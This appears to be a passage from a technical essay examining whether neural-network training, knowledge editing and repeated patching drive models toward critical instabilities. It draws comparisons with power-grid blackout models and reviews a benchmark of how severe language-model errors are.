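A network can therefore be critical in many different configurations, and can move between them without leaving the critical state. If developers keep updating a model, large changes in its weights would not necessarily take it away from a critical point, provided that the feedback keeps acting. Sormunen and colleagues suggest that a drifting system might also encounter a second kind of instability, though in their simulations the drift slowed and stopped.

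Gradient descent changes each weight according to how that weight affects the loss. It has no comparable rule that automatically weakens the inputs of a very active unit.

### A rule that brings deep networks to the critical point

Vock and Meisel added a rule of this kind to artificial networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 units. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Show the network a batch of 32 images of handwritten digits.
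2. Pick half of the units at random and measure how much the output of each varies from image to image. This is the unit's activity.
3. Compare it with the average activity of the pixels in the images themselves.
4. If the unit is more active than the pixels, shrink a random 1% of its incoming weights by 0.001. If it is less active, enlarge them by the same amount.

The starting weights differed in size by up to a factor of eight between networks. Each layer initially multiplied a faint signal by about a third in the weakest network and by about 2.6 in the strongest. After 20 passes through the images, all the networks had σ close to 1, λ close to 0 and the same average weight size. The rule uses only the activity of single units, not σ or λ.

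The result for σ is less surprising than it looks, because the rule pushes the activity of the units towards that of the input, and σ is the ratio of output activity to input activity. With a threshold twice as high, the same rule would presumably settle near σ = 2. Vock and Meisel in effect chose the set point when they tied the threshold to the input, whereas nobody chooses the set point of a sandpile. The result for λ is more informative, because a network can keep its activity constant from layer to layer while tiny differences between inputs still grow.

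Vock and Meisel's experiment shows that a network can reach the boundary, but they did not measure avalanches, so it does not show that power-law events follow. The experiment also lacks a real equivalent of toppling, because the threshold determines which way the rule adjusts a unit's weights and does not affect whether the unit passes on a disturbance.

### What gradient descent does without the rule

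Vock and Meisel then trained similar networks to recognise the digits and applied the rule after every training step. They tried five adjustment sizes, from 0.00001 to 0.001. With larger adjustments, λ stayed closer to 0 but accuracy was lower. Plain gradient descent had steadily pushed λ above 0 on this task, so in this network it lacked the feedback needed to keep λ near 0 and also pushed λ away from it.

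Accuracy probably fell because the rule undid part of what each training step had achieved. Its adjustments pointed slightly against those of gradient descent, and more so when the rule was stronger. Vock and Meisel's earlier penalty on λ, which had raised accuracy in smaller networks, was part of the loss, so each step could balance learning the task with approaching a critical state. A critical state may therefore be compatible with learning the task, even if this rule for reaching one interferes with learning.

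This is the most direct test so far of whether gradient descent brings a network to a critical point, and in this network it did not. The test covers one simple architecture, one easy task and one learning rate. Elsewhere, training brought two deep image networks to the boundary but left Ren and Feng's larger recurrent networks subcritical. If learning generally drove networks to a critical state, these networks should have ended up in roughly the same state.

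Ren and Feng also point out that their networks lack a slow drive when processing text. A new word arrives at every step, whether or not the activity from earlier words has died down. A sandpile driven this way would have overlapping avalanches.

### The argument that learning leads to a critical state in general

Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout (2021), in *Self-organized criticality in neural networks*, reach the opposite conclusion by a general argument. They divide a network into fast quantities, which are the activities of its units, and slow ones, which are its weights. Let x be the distance of an activity from its usual value and q the distance of a weight from its value at the minimum of the loss. A unit's input contains products of weights and activities, so a squared error contains a term in which both are squared:

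loss ≈ ½(c₀ + c₁q²)x² + ½c₂q²

where c₀, c₁ and c₂ are constants. The activity changes with every example while the weight hardly moves. Katsnelson and colleagues assume that the activity fluctuates in the way a physical system does at a fixed temperature T. Averaging over x then gives the free energy, which combines the average loss with the amount of random variation:

F(q) = (T/2) × ln(c₀ + c₁q²) + ½c₂q²

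They next assume that the probability density of q is proportional to e^(−κF), where κ is another constant. The logarithm in the exponent becomes a power:

p(q) ∝ (c₀ + c₁q²)^(−κT/2) × e^(−κc₂q²/2)

The first factor dominates at intermediate distances, where the density falls as q^(−κT), but the second dominates at large distances, where the density falls like a bell curve.

The algebra is sound, but the model produces a power law without a critical point. No value of T, κ or the other constants separates disturbances that fade from disturbances that grow, and no event in the model sets off another. The exponent depends on κT, which the theory does not fix, so almost any measured exponent would fit. Katsnelson and colleagues take the assumption about e^(−κF) from a broader theory of learning that treats networks as thermodynamic systems, and do not derive it from gradient descent. The prediction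 is mildly reassuring about failures, because the largest fluctuations have a light tail.

To test the theory, they trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, one image at a time, for about 3,000 passes. Over another 200 passes, they recorded how far a few randomly chosen weights moved at each step. The distribution had the predicted shape, with a peak near zero, a roughly straight stretch on logarithmic axes and a bell-curve decline at the largest sizes. But they did not compare the straight stretch with a lognormal or any other alternative distribution. They also measured single steps, whereas the formula describes distances from a minimum. They justify the substitution by suggesting that the network keeps hopping between many nearby minima.

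A mix of easy and difficult images could explain this more simply. When each batch is a single image, each update moves a weight by essentially the learning rate times the slope of the loss for that image. After 3,000 passes, most images are easy and produce tiny slopes, while a few difficult ones still produce large slopes. The resulting mix of small and large movements can easily look like a power law over part of its range.

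### A power law from one weight and one bias

Vanchurin's later work supports the simpler explanation. Kukleva and Vanchurin (2024), in *Dataset-learning duality and emergent criticality*, start by observing that the weights of a fully trained network hardly change. Each training step is then a fixed function of the example that caused it, so the distribution of steps follows from the distribution of the data and the shape of the loss, a correspondence the title calls "duality".

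They illustrate it with a network that has one input, one output, one weight and one bias, and sorts numbers drawn from two bell curves. Suppose the output passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. When the network classifies an example correctly by a margin y, the slope of the usual cross-entropy loss is about e^(−y). Each extra unit of margin thus divides the step by the same factor. If the margins are spread fairly evenly, steps between 0.001 and 0.01 are as common as steps between 0.01 and 0.1, which means that the density falls as 1/size. Other combinations of output function and loss give other exponents:

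| Output function | Loss | Density exponent | Number of steps in a tenfold band, compared with the band below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for negative inputs, a straight line above | Squared error | 0 | 10 times as many |
| The same | Fourth power of the error | 2/3 | About 2.2 times as many |
| Sigmoid | Squared error or cross-entropy | 1 | The same number |
| Straight line between 0 and 1, zero elsewhere | Cross-entropy | 2 | A tenth as many |

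The simulations agreed with these exponents over limited ranges, although the bell curves in the data visibly bent the power law for the sigmoid with cross-entropy. Only the distribution in the last row, with a = 1, is heavy-tailed in the usual sense, because the slope of the loss grows without limit as the output approaches the wrong answer. In the first row, all step sizes within the range are equally common.

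Kukleva and Vanchurin call these results emergent criticality because they use "criticality" to mean a power-law distribution of fluctuations. Nothing here is critical in the stricter sense. The network has a single output unit, so a disturbance has no other unit to spread to, and the data contain no power law. Language models use a many-class version of the sigmoid with cross-entropy, so a power law among their small training steps would be weak evidence of anything beyond the shape of that loss.

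### Strongly correlated neurons

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, looked for self-organisation in the connections between units. They trained small networks on the same digits and linked two units in a graph whenever the correlation between their activities exceeded a threshold, usually 0.5. The links multiplied during the first hundred or so training steps, joining many of the units into one large cluster, then thinned out over the remaining 200,000 steps. In the early phase, the size of the largest cluster was proportional to the number of units, as it would be at a percolation transition, the point where scattered links first connect a large part of a network.

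At the end of training, the number of links per unit followed a power law over a limited range, with a density exponent of 1.34. Liu and Wang describe this final state as quasi-critical. But the early transition faded in larger networks, which kept most of their links to the end, so this trend gives no reason to expect a stronger effect in very large networks.

Their explanation relies on a feedback loop in which a strong connection makes the activities of two units more correlated, correlated units receive larger slopes, and larger slopes strengthen the connection further. This feedback is positive, whereas self-organised criticality needs negative feedback to lower the control parameter when it gets too high. Self-reinforcement can still create heavy tails, as random multiplication does. Liu and Wang simulated a mixture of reinforcement and random redistribution, and found that the weights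 had a tail exponent of about 0.6/P, where P is a setting they call the critical probability. The exponent is about 1.6 at P = 0.37, the value that best matched their trained networks, and 2 at P = 0.3. It varies smoothly with P, which is further evidence against a critical point.

They also report that later training weakens redundant connections. This weakening could in principle provide the missing opposing effect, but they have not shown that it depends on how far the network is from a critical point.

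They found that early in training, the losses on individual images followed a lognormal distribution. After about a hundred steps, the distribution became heavy-tailed and looked more like a power law, because training had reduced the losses on most images but left a few very large. Carlson and Doyle's account of optimisation with limited resources would lead us to expect this even without a critical state.

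Another of Liu and Wang's results more closely resembles avalanche behaviour. For each digit, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still recognise it. The sizes of these parts had a density exponent of about 1.5, the same as in a critical branching process and in some recordings of brain activity. But the parts are structures rather than events set off by one disturbance. They were also larger in larger networks, and Liu and Wang pooled the results from all their networks, which ranged from about 30 to 1,010 units. The exponent may therefore depend on which networks they trained. This is difficult to check because the paper leaves its detailed methods for a later publication.

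### Which parts ordinary training contains

| Model | Drive | Threshold | Spreading rule | Feedback | Does ordinary training contain these parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sormunen and colleagues' adaptive network | New random links | A node fires or stays inactive | Firing nodes set off others | Firing nodes lose incoming links | Only a slow drive |
| Vock and Meisel's rule | Small increases in the weights of quiet units | The activity of the input | Signals pass between layers, without toppling | Active units lose input strength | Signals pass between layers, but the feedback is missing |
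| Katsnelson and colleagues' argument | Slow changes in the weights | None | None | The loss pulls weights towards its minimum | Yes, but they do not create a critical point |
| Kukleva and Vanchurin's toy network | One example at a time | None | None | The same pull, near the minimum | Yes, but they do not create a critical point |
| Liu and Wang's correlated units | Random batches | A correlation chosen by the researchers | None from one failure to another | Strong connections get stronger | Probably, but the feedback has the wrong sign |

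In the models with suitable feedback, the designers built it in. Ordinary training at the edge of stability also has suitable feedback, but no known rule for how changes spread. When signals pass through layers, a change in one unit affects many others, but gradient descent does not reliably bring the signals' growth back to the critical boundary. Self-organised criticality would need spreading and feedback to act on the same quantity.

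### Avalanches in the gradients

The missing spreading rule might be hidden in the gradients, since the slope for one weight depends on the values of many others. The physicist Ping Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looked for such links with a probe based on the Olami–Feder–Christensen earthquake model. It treats the slope for each weight as the stress in a cell:

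1. Assign every weight to a node of an artificial network with about four links per node.
2. Set the threshold so that the steepest 10% of the slopes exceed it, and call those weights active.
3. Let every active weight give up 30% of its slope and divide this equally among its neighbours.
4. Repeat with the same threshold until no weight is active or 20 rounds have passed. The size of the avalanche is the total number of activations.

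Wang then measured how the largest avalanche grows with the number of weights N, and expressed this as N^D. The networks came in eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, and learned XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. D was 0.90 before learning and 1.20 afterwards, while slopes drawn independently from a bell curve gave 0.99. Between 81 and 2,001 weights, the largest avalanche would therefore grow about 18-fold before learning and 47-fold after it, compared with about 25-fold at D = 1. Wang interprets the rise in D as a passage from a subcritical to a supercritical state and as a case of self-organised criticality.

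A companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), applied the probe to networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. These networks showed true grokking, in which test accuracy rises after a delay. D moved in the opposite direction, from 1.12 to 0.92. It stayed above 1 in runs that never generalised, and the two groups' D values diverged 100 to 200 passes before test accuracy rose. D could therefore be a useful early sign of generalisation, whether or not it is related to criticality.

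Wang suggests that D = 1 attracts the networks, because they approach it from both sides. But an attracting state should hold a system near it, and these networks pass through D = 1 and move away on the other side. The XOR networks ended twice as far from 1 as they had started.

A more serious problem is that the probe supplies the threshold, the links and the spreading rule. In ordinary training, an active weight does not pass part of its slope to four neighbours, and the artificial links are unrelated to the connections of the network under study. The avalanches are therefore responses to the probe and may have no counterpart in training. The Hessian would be a more natural source of links, because it describes how changing one weight alters the slopes for all the others.

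The design also makes values of D near 1 more likely. A tenth of the weights are active at the start, however the slopes are arranged, so an avalanche cannot be much smaller than N/10, and the limit of 20 rounds keeps it below 20N. The avalanche therefore starts from many weights at once, whereas a sandpile avalanche starts from a single small disturbance. Wang reports that D hardly changes with the layout of the artificial links, but tested this with independent random slopes, for which the layout should matter little.

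In the XOR study, the redistributed slopes also fed back into training and changed the direction of the typical update by about 30 degrees. The companion study repeated the measurements with the probe kept out of training, which changed D by up to 0.11 for XOR and 0.14 for addition. Wang considers these changes small, but only one of the four main values of D, the 1.20 for XOR, differs from 1 by more than the largest change for its task.

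XOR is a very limited test because it has only four possible inputs. The networks were trained and tested on all four, so the experiment cannot separate memorising from generalising. The avalanche sizes for any one network covered less than 1.5 powers of ten, which Wang acknowledges is too narrow to fit a power law reliably. Wang relies instead on finite-size scaling across networks whose number of weights varies 25-fold. Bak and his co-authors used grids with the same 25-fold range, from 100 to 2,500 cells, and it proved too narrow.

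In *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang and Du (2026) applied the probe to two families of language models without letting it affect training. For four Pico-LM models, they used published gradients covering 0.6 million to 151 million weights per model. For five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, they used the changes between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. After the early phase of training, D averaged 0.988 for Pico-LM and 0.996 for Pythia, and it did not correlate significantly with how performance varied with model size.

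Avalanche durations differed more. In Pico-LM, they were roughly three times as long in the largest model as in the smallest, while in Pythia they hardly varied with size. Wang and Du then shuffled the slopes randomly among the weights, which preserves the slopes' sizes but removes any relation between particular weights. In Pico-LM, durations still grew with model size almost as before, so they evidently depended on how unequal the slopes were and hardly at all on links between them. In Pythia, about three quarters of the difference from random noise remained after shuffling.

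Wang and Du's claims are much more cautious than those in the XOR study. They do not claim that language-model training is an example of classical self-organised criticality, or that D near 1 is enough to establish a critical state. They also state that an avalanche in their probe need not correspond to a failure.

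## Repeated updating and repair

Even if a single training run leaves a network well short of an instability, a long series of updates might carry it there. The people who run a system can also push it toward its limits by demanding more of it after each repair.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network that has trained for a long time can lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) studied this effect and introduced a test called Continual ImageNet. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks but may still learn new ones.

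The test uses 1,000 categories of photographs, with 600 training images and 100 test images in each, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Each task is to tell two categories apart. Vock and Meisel trained networks on 2,000 of these tasks in a row, so each category came up about four times on average, and each task took 250 passes through its training images. Later pairs should be no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well.

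Under standard training, accuracy fell and λ rose well above 0, into the supercritical regime. Vock and Meisel then tried Dohare and colleagues' remedy. To find idle units, it scores each unit by its activity multiplied by the total strength of its outgoing connections, averaged over time, and it resets a small share of the units with low scores. A reset unit restarts with outgoing weights of zero, so it has no immediate effect on the rest of the network. Resetting more units raised accuracy and kept λ closer to 0. Vock and Meisel's own penalty on λ improved accuracy by the same amount without any resets.

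### Whether losing the critical state is the cause

Vock and Meisel conclude, for two good reasons, that networks lose plasticity because they lose criticality. First, they intervened on λ directly with the penalty, rather than only observing a correlation. Second, when they plotted accuracy against λ, the results for the penalty and for the resets fell on the same curve.

But the penalty can change λ only by changing the weights. Limiting how strongly a network stretches its inputs may also keep its weights small or its units responsive, and either effect, rather than the change in λ, could preserve the ability to learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several rival explanations, including ones based on dormant units, directions of curvature and spectral collapse, and one that separates several causes.

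The relationship also fails when the penalty is strong, as accuracy then slipped although λ moved even closer to 0. Vock and Meisel attribute this to a strong penalty overwriting what the network has learned, which is plausible but means that λ is not the only thing controlling accuracy. A cleaner test would be to take a network that has already lost plasticity, bring λ back to 0 and check whether the network learns as well as a new one.

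Even if the researchers are right about the cause, the result counts against self-organisation, because repeated training carried these networks past the critical point and they did not return until the researchers intervened. The result does support the simpler worry that long sequences of updates can make a network unstable.

Language models lose plasticity too. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, on a series of languages. It then measured how well they could still learn Vietnamese, which was not in the series. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew proportionally less than model size. If developers lengthen training in proportion to size, a large enough model would therefore start to decline before its training ended. Models trained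 on an unchanging mixture of languages also lost plasticity, so the loss does not require switching between tasks.

### Thousands of small edits

Knowledge editing adjusts a few of a model's weight matrices to change a fact the model has learned, which takes much less compute than retraining. Since each edit is small, a long sequence of them resembles slowly adding grains to a sandpile.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes 2,000 edits to the language model LLaMA3, made in 20 rounds of 100 with a method called MEMIT. In the early rounds, the edits worked and the model's general abilities held steady. After round 10, editing success and general abilities both deteriorated rapidly, then collapsed almost entirely. Meanwhile, the directions in which the edited layers stretch signals most had been rotating gradually and at a fairly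 steady rate.

The number of edits a model can take varies greatly. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five pairings of a model with an editing method. After 1,000 edits, three scored between 0.21 and 0.28 on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 0.25. The editing method MEMIT ruined Mistral but left Qwen at 0.61. Every edit succeeded, so a developer who checked only whether each edit had worked would have missed the damage.

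In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply within 50 edits, stayed in a narrow range up to 200, and fell to nearly zero at 250 for two of the editing methods. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) reports that most methods took models from solving every test problem to solving almost none. One model stopped producing usable output, and another kept repeating the programming keyword "def".

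Other methods avoid a sudden collapse. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) finds that general abilities fluctuate and tend to decline under older methods, while its own method, which keeps the edited model close to the original, largely preserves them. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested several methods over 10,000 edits. Some caused a decline only after thousands of edits. The best methods, designed to give the same result as making all the edits at once, kept the model's abilities and the overall size of its weights stable. Across methods, abilities declined as the weights drifted.

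Accumulated drift is probably enough to explain the abrupt failure. If every edit moves the weights a little further from where training left them, and the model works only within a certain distance of that point, it will fail abruptly once the accumulated edits exceed that distance. This account does not require one failure to set off another. There is also no feedback, because a collapse does not return the model to a safe state, and the next edit adds to the damage.

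None of these studies seems to give a distribution of the sizes of the drops. Testing after every 100 edits makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single edit, and each model collapses only once. A better experiment would make a thousand copies of a model at several stages, apply a different edit to each copy and record how far its score drops. These drops should vary widely in size near a critical point, and nearly all should be tiny far from one. Even this experiment would cover only about one and a half powers of ten in size, because a score that starts at 0.60 can drop by only about 35 points before it reaches the level of guessing, and a drop of less than one point is hard to detect with 1,000 questions.

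### Collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs by rewarding the good ones. Long training of this kind also sometimes ends in sudden collapse. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) trained small language models to use software tools. One model's reward often dropped suddenly, mainly because the model began to mix up the special tokens that mark the parts of a tool call. Its underlying abilities were largely intact. Training it on worked examples first made the reinforcement learning smooth, but another model still collapsed occasionally after the same preparation.

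*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses a working definition in which a long-reasoning model has collapsed when its average reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on one mathematics test, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. By this definition, every run that penalised length for both wrong and correct answers eventually collapsed, however small the penalty, though the timing was irregular. One run that penalised length only for correct answers also collapsed.

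*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the closest thing to a spreading rule. It trains small networks without correct answers by rewarding agreement with the majority of a network's own attempts. A change that makes one answer more likely can shift the answers to other questions in the same direction. In some runs this reinforced itself until the network gave the same answer to every question, which received the full reward while accuracy fell to chance. In one setting, 17 of 42 runs ended this way. This all-or-nothing outcome is closer to the abrupt transition behind self-organised bistability than to a power law.

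How a system responds to a disturbance also depends on the training method. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), a single jump in the learning rate permanently ruined a simulated runner trained with the algorithm PPO, but not the runners trained with two other algorithms, which had performed about as well before the jump. Language models can also train without collapsing. *JustRL* (2025) used a simple recipe on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the average reward rose smoothly, without sudden drops.

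### A power grid that settles near its limit

All these cases lack a feedback that brings the system back toward its critical point. People can supply that feedback. The best-developed example is a model of electric power grids, which *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes in detail.

For example, two parallel power lines might each carry 40 units of power and have capacity for 100. If one fails, the other can carry all 80 units, so nobody loses power. But if demand grows by 2% a year, each line carries 50 units after about 11 years, and from then on the failure of one overloads the other. If engineers respond to the resulting blackout by raising both capacities by 10%, growth uses up the new margin in about five years, and the failure of one line would again overload the other.

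The full model, called OPA after the institutions that developed it, repeats this process on a network with hundreds of lines. One simulated day runs as follows:

1. Demand rises by about 0.005%, which amounts to 2% a year.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing. If one fails, its power shifts to other lines, and the program reschedules the generators to meet demand as well as it can.
3. Any line that this overloads may fail too. The program reschedules again, and continues until no more lines fail.
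4. The size of the blackout is the amount of demand that the grid could not serve.
5. By the next day, engineers have repaired the lines that failed or were overloaded, and have raised their capacity slightly.

When a power grid is strong, blackouts are rare and prompt few upgrades, so growing demand weakens the grid. Blackouts then become more frequent and prompt more upgrades, which strengthen it again. In one of Dobson and colleagues' simulations, the average line settled at about 70% of its capacity, a figure nobody had chosen. Blackout sizes then followed a power law over part of their range.

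A simpler model shows why load acts as the control parameter. It has 1,000 components, whose loads are spread evenly between some minimum and the failure point of 1. Whenever a component fails, every other component receives an extra 0.0004. If the average load is L, the loads cover a range of 2 − 2L, so the average number of further failures that one failure causes is

σ = 1,000 × 0.0004 / (2 − 2L) = 0.2 / (1 − L)

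This gives σ = 0.5 at an average load of 0.6 and σ = 1 at 0.8. At 0.9, σ is 2, and 80% of disturbances make all 1,000 components fail. An operator who raised the load from 0.6 to 0.75 would see only somewhat larger failures, and might conclude that the load could safely go much higher.

### What the blackout records show

Records from several countries give broadly similar exponents. Most of the figures below come from Dobson and colleagues, and the European ones come from *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023). All the figures are converted here from density exponents to tail exponents.

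| Grid or model | Measure of size | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Various | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Sweden | Energy not supplied | 0.6 |
| Norway | Power lost | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | 0.6 |
| China | Energy not supplied; power lost | 0.8; 0.9 |
| Europe | Energy not supplied; power lost | 0.7; 1.1 |
| OPA model | Power lost | 0.6 |
| Critical branching process | Number of failures | 0.5 |

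Most of these exponents are below 1, so the largest blackouts account for much of the total damage. (*Not Normal* gives 1.5 to 2 for grid failures, which would agree with the table if those figures were density exponents.)

In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), Carreras, Newman and colleagues also compared 15 years of North American blackouts with a sandpile model. Both had power-law tails and moderate correlations over long periods. According to *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015), researchers have also checked OPA against historical statistics for the western North American grid.

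This makes the model credible but does not establish that real grids organise themselves. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) argues that there is too little statistical evidence for self-organisation in real networks. Highly optimised tolerance is a rival explanation, which assumes that engineers place limited protection where it does the most good. Dobson and colleagues report that Stubna and Fowler used it to fit the North American data, and that the fit improved when Stubna and Fowler allowed for some misplaced protection.

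Another objection is that blackout sizes may not follow a power law. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, note that several studies found blackouts to be either very small or very large, with few in between, as in an abrupt transition. They conclude that the distribution depends on how much overload the lines tolerate and on the rules by which overloaded lines fail. The same grid could therefore have power-law blackouts under one set of operating rules and occasional system-wide collapses under another.

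Some heavy tails in outage records probably come from the weather. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) examines six years of records from a local utility in the north-eastern United States. For events with at least 10 outages, the tail exponent was 1.3 overall, but 0.5 for events caused mainly by weather, 1.03 for those caused by trees and 2.51 for the rest. An event ten times larger was about three times rarer if weather caused it, and more than 300 times rarer if neither weather nor trees caused it. In a critical system, the trigger should matter much less. But the weather figure comes from only 29 events, and local lines differ from the long-distance networks in Dobson and colleagues' model.

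### Repair as the source of the problem

Po, Yeung and colleagues (2016), in *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality*, reduce the feedback to a single rule, under which engineers rebuild each failed line with a fixed margin above the current that broke it. This rule alone brings the model grid to an apparently critical state. The tail exponent was about 0.54 whether the margin was 1% or 320%, and the largest failures grew with the size of the grid, as finite-size scaling requires.

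Spare capacity may still be useful. Po and colleagues set each increase in demand to the same percentage as the margin, so a grid with larger margins also faced larger jumps in demand. They also found that the average load on the lines rose between large blackouts, while the record of earlier blackouts did little to predict the next one. An operator would therefore learn more from measuring how close components are to their limits than from counting failures.

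Preventing small failures can make large ones more common. Dobson and colleagues changed OPA so that overloaded lines could fail only when ten or more were overloaded, to represent operators who handle minor trouble well. Small failures became rarer, but large ones were more common once the grid had settled into its new balance. Dobson and colleagues compare this with putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until a much larger fire is possible.

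The opposite strategy is to cause small failures on purpose. Cajueiro and Andrade showed in sandpile models that triggering well-chosen small and medium avalanches releases load and makes large ones rarer. Another option is to strengthen components before they fail. Hoffmann and Payton found in a model of a transmission network that upgrading lines at random, whether or not they had failed, suppresses self-organised criticality, apparently because it breaks up clusters of lines close to their limits. Po and colleagues likewise recommend proactive maintenance.

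### Deploying, failing and patching

A developer might run an AI system in a similar way, giving it more users, harder tasks and more autonomy until something goes wrong, then patching the fault and continuing. This is an analogy, and none of the sources here tests it. Some parts of this loop are present in AI development to a greater degree than others.

| Part of the loop | Power grid | AI system |
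|---|---|---|
| Slow drive | Growing demand | Wider use and greater autonomy, if developers extend them while things go well |
| Threshold | The capacity of a line | Perhaps the number or difficulty of cases that safeguards and human reviewers can handle |
| Spreading rule | Power from a failed line moves to others | Depends on how people connect the system to other models and software |
| Feedback | Upgrades to the lines that failed | Patches, retraining and tighter limits after a failure |

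The feedback is the most convincing part of the argument. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) explicitly treat retraining, policy changes and tighter controls on a system's actions as repairs. Upgrading a power line does not usually weaken the lines around it, but the editing experiments show that many successful patches can together ruin a model. Repeated patching could therefore use up the safety margin it is meant to restore. Patches to permissions or monitoring software do not carry this particular risk, because they do not change the weights.

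Developers can also interrupt the drive. The loop depends on them extending autonomy merely because nothing has failed recently. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in use. A developer who follows this advice extends autonomy because of evidence about the controls.

If the loop operated, more demanding use would tend to offset improvements in reliability, and the failure rate would settle at a roughly constant level. The nearest available data concern self-driving cars. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when cars left autonomous mode during road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI, but showed no clear trend at Waymo or Zoox.

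Rates fell at two of the four companies, which does not look like a system held at a fixed distance from failure. But two years may be too short for a balance to emerge, and the analysis counts interruptions without adjusting for changes in the routes or measuring how serious the interruptions were. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues find that no public collection of field records yet links each failure to how much work the agents did and to the version and settings in use. Testing the analogy would require such records, along with the size of each failure and the dates when developers extended or restricted the agents' autonomy.

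## How the severity of model errors is distributed

Almost no field records of AI failures give the size of each failure, so researchers have mostly graded finished models' answers in tests. The most detailed attempt is *ERRORQUAKE*, Jason Wang's benchmark of 21 language models with published weights.

### How the grading works

The questions cover eight subjects, including law, biology and finance, at five levels of difficulty. Each answer gets a grade from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A 1 means a detail is wrong but the answer is essentially right. A 2 means a typical reader would rely on a wrong claim, and a 3 means the whole answer depends on one. A 4 means the model has confidently invented much of the answer, for example by citing a statute that does not exist.

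Two other language models graded each answer, and a third joined in when their grades differed by more than one point. These judges agreed only moderately and graded harshly. A human expert checked 340 answers that had received a 2 and thought about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Three experts also graded 519 answers from 15 models without seeing the judges' grades. The experts agreed well with one another, and their ranking of the models by how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases correlated at 0.89 with the judges' ranking. The comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute numbers of severe errors.

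Wang fitted five distributions to each model's errors. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cut-off for 4 and an exponential for 4. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model.

A stretched exponential has a heavier tail than an exponential only if the power in its exponent is below 1. Wang calls the 17 non-exponential cases heavy-tailed, but the counts suggest that the power is above 1 here, which would make the tail lighter. The table gives errors per million questions for two of the models, estimated from about 4,000 answers each.

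| Grade | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 587,000 | 586,000 |
| 1.5 or higher | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.5 or higher | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.5 or higher | 501 | 752 |

Measured in grades, the tails look light over most of the scale. If they were heavy, the count would fall by a smaller factor with each successive row. For DeepSeek, the factor instead grows from about 4 to 14 to 22. In all 21 models, the count falls by a larger factor between 1.5 and 2.5 than between 0.5 and 1.5.

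### Equal error rates, different tails

Wang compares models using the seismologists' formula, in which the number of errors with a grade of at least m is proportional to 10^(−bm). A smaller b means that severe errors are more common relative to mild ones. In the main example, b is 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral, although their error rates are equal. Under this formula, raising the minimum grade by one would divide the number of errors by about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral.

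The example is weaker than it looks because Wang's procedure sets a separate lower cut-off for each model. In the full results, the cut-off was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. Errors thin out faster at the upper end in every model, so a higher cut-off tends to give a steeper slope. With a cut-off of 0.5, Ministral's b is 0.534, slightly below DeepSeek's. Both models also had 17 answers graded 3 or higher.

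The general claim has better support. With the judges' grades, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b. With human grades the number was 85, though Wang only briefly describes how most of those grades were collected. A more direct test, which compares the number of answers graded 3 or higher, found 58 pairs with similar error rates but clearly different numbers of these severe errors. For example, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.1-8B were wrong on 59.2% and 60.7% of questions, but Llama made three times as many severe errors.

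### Whether larger models have heavier tails

Wang's most relevant result for the proposal that scaling pushes networks toward larger failures is the correlation between model size and b. Among 14 dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the rank correlation was −0.56 with the judges' grades. With human grades for 11 models, it was −0.86. Since a lower b means a heavier upper tail, larger models would tend to have heavier upper tails.

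The result depends on the cut-off. When every model has the same cut-off, larger models appear to have lighter tails (the correlation is +0.84 at a cut-off of 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5). According to Wang, both findings are real, because larger models make relatively few moderate errors but relatively many extreme ones.

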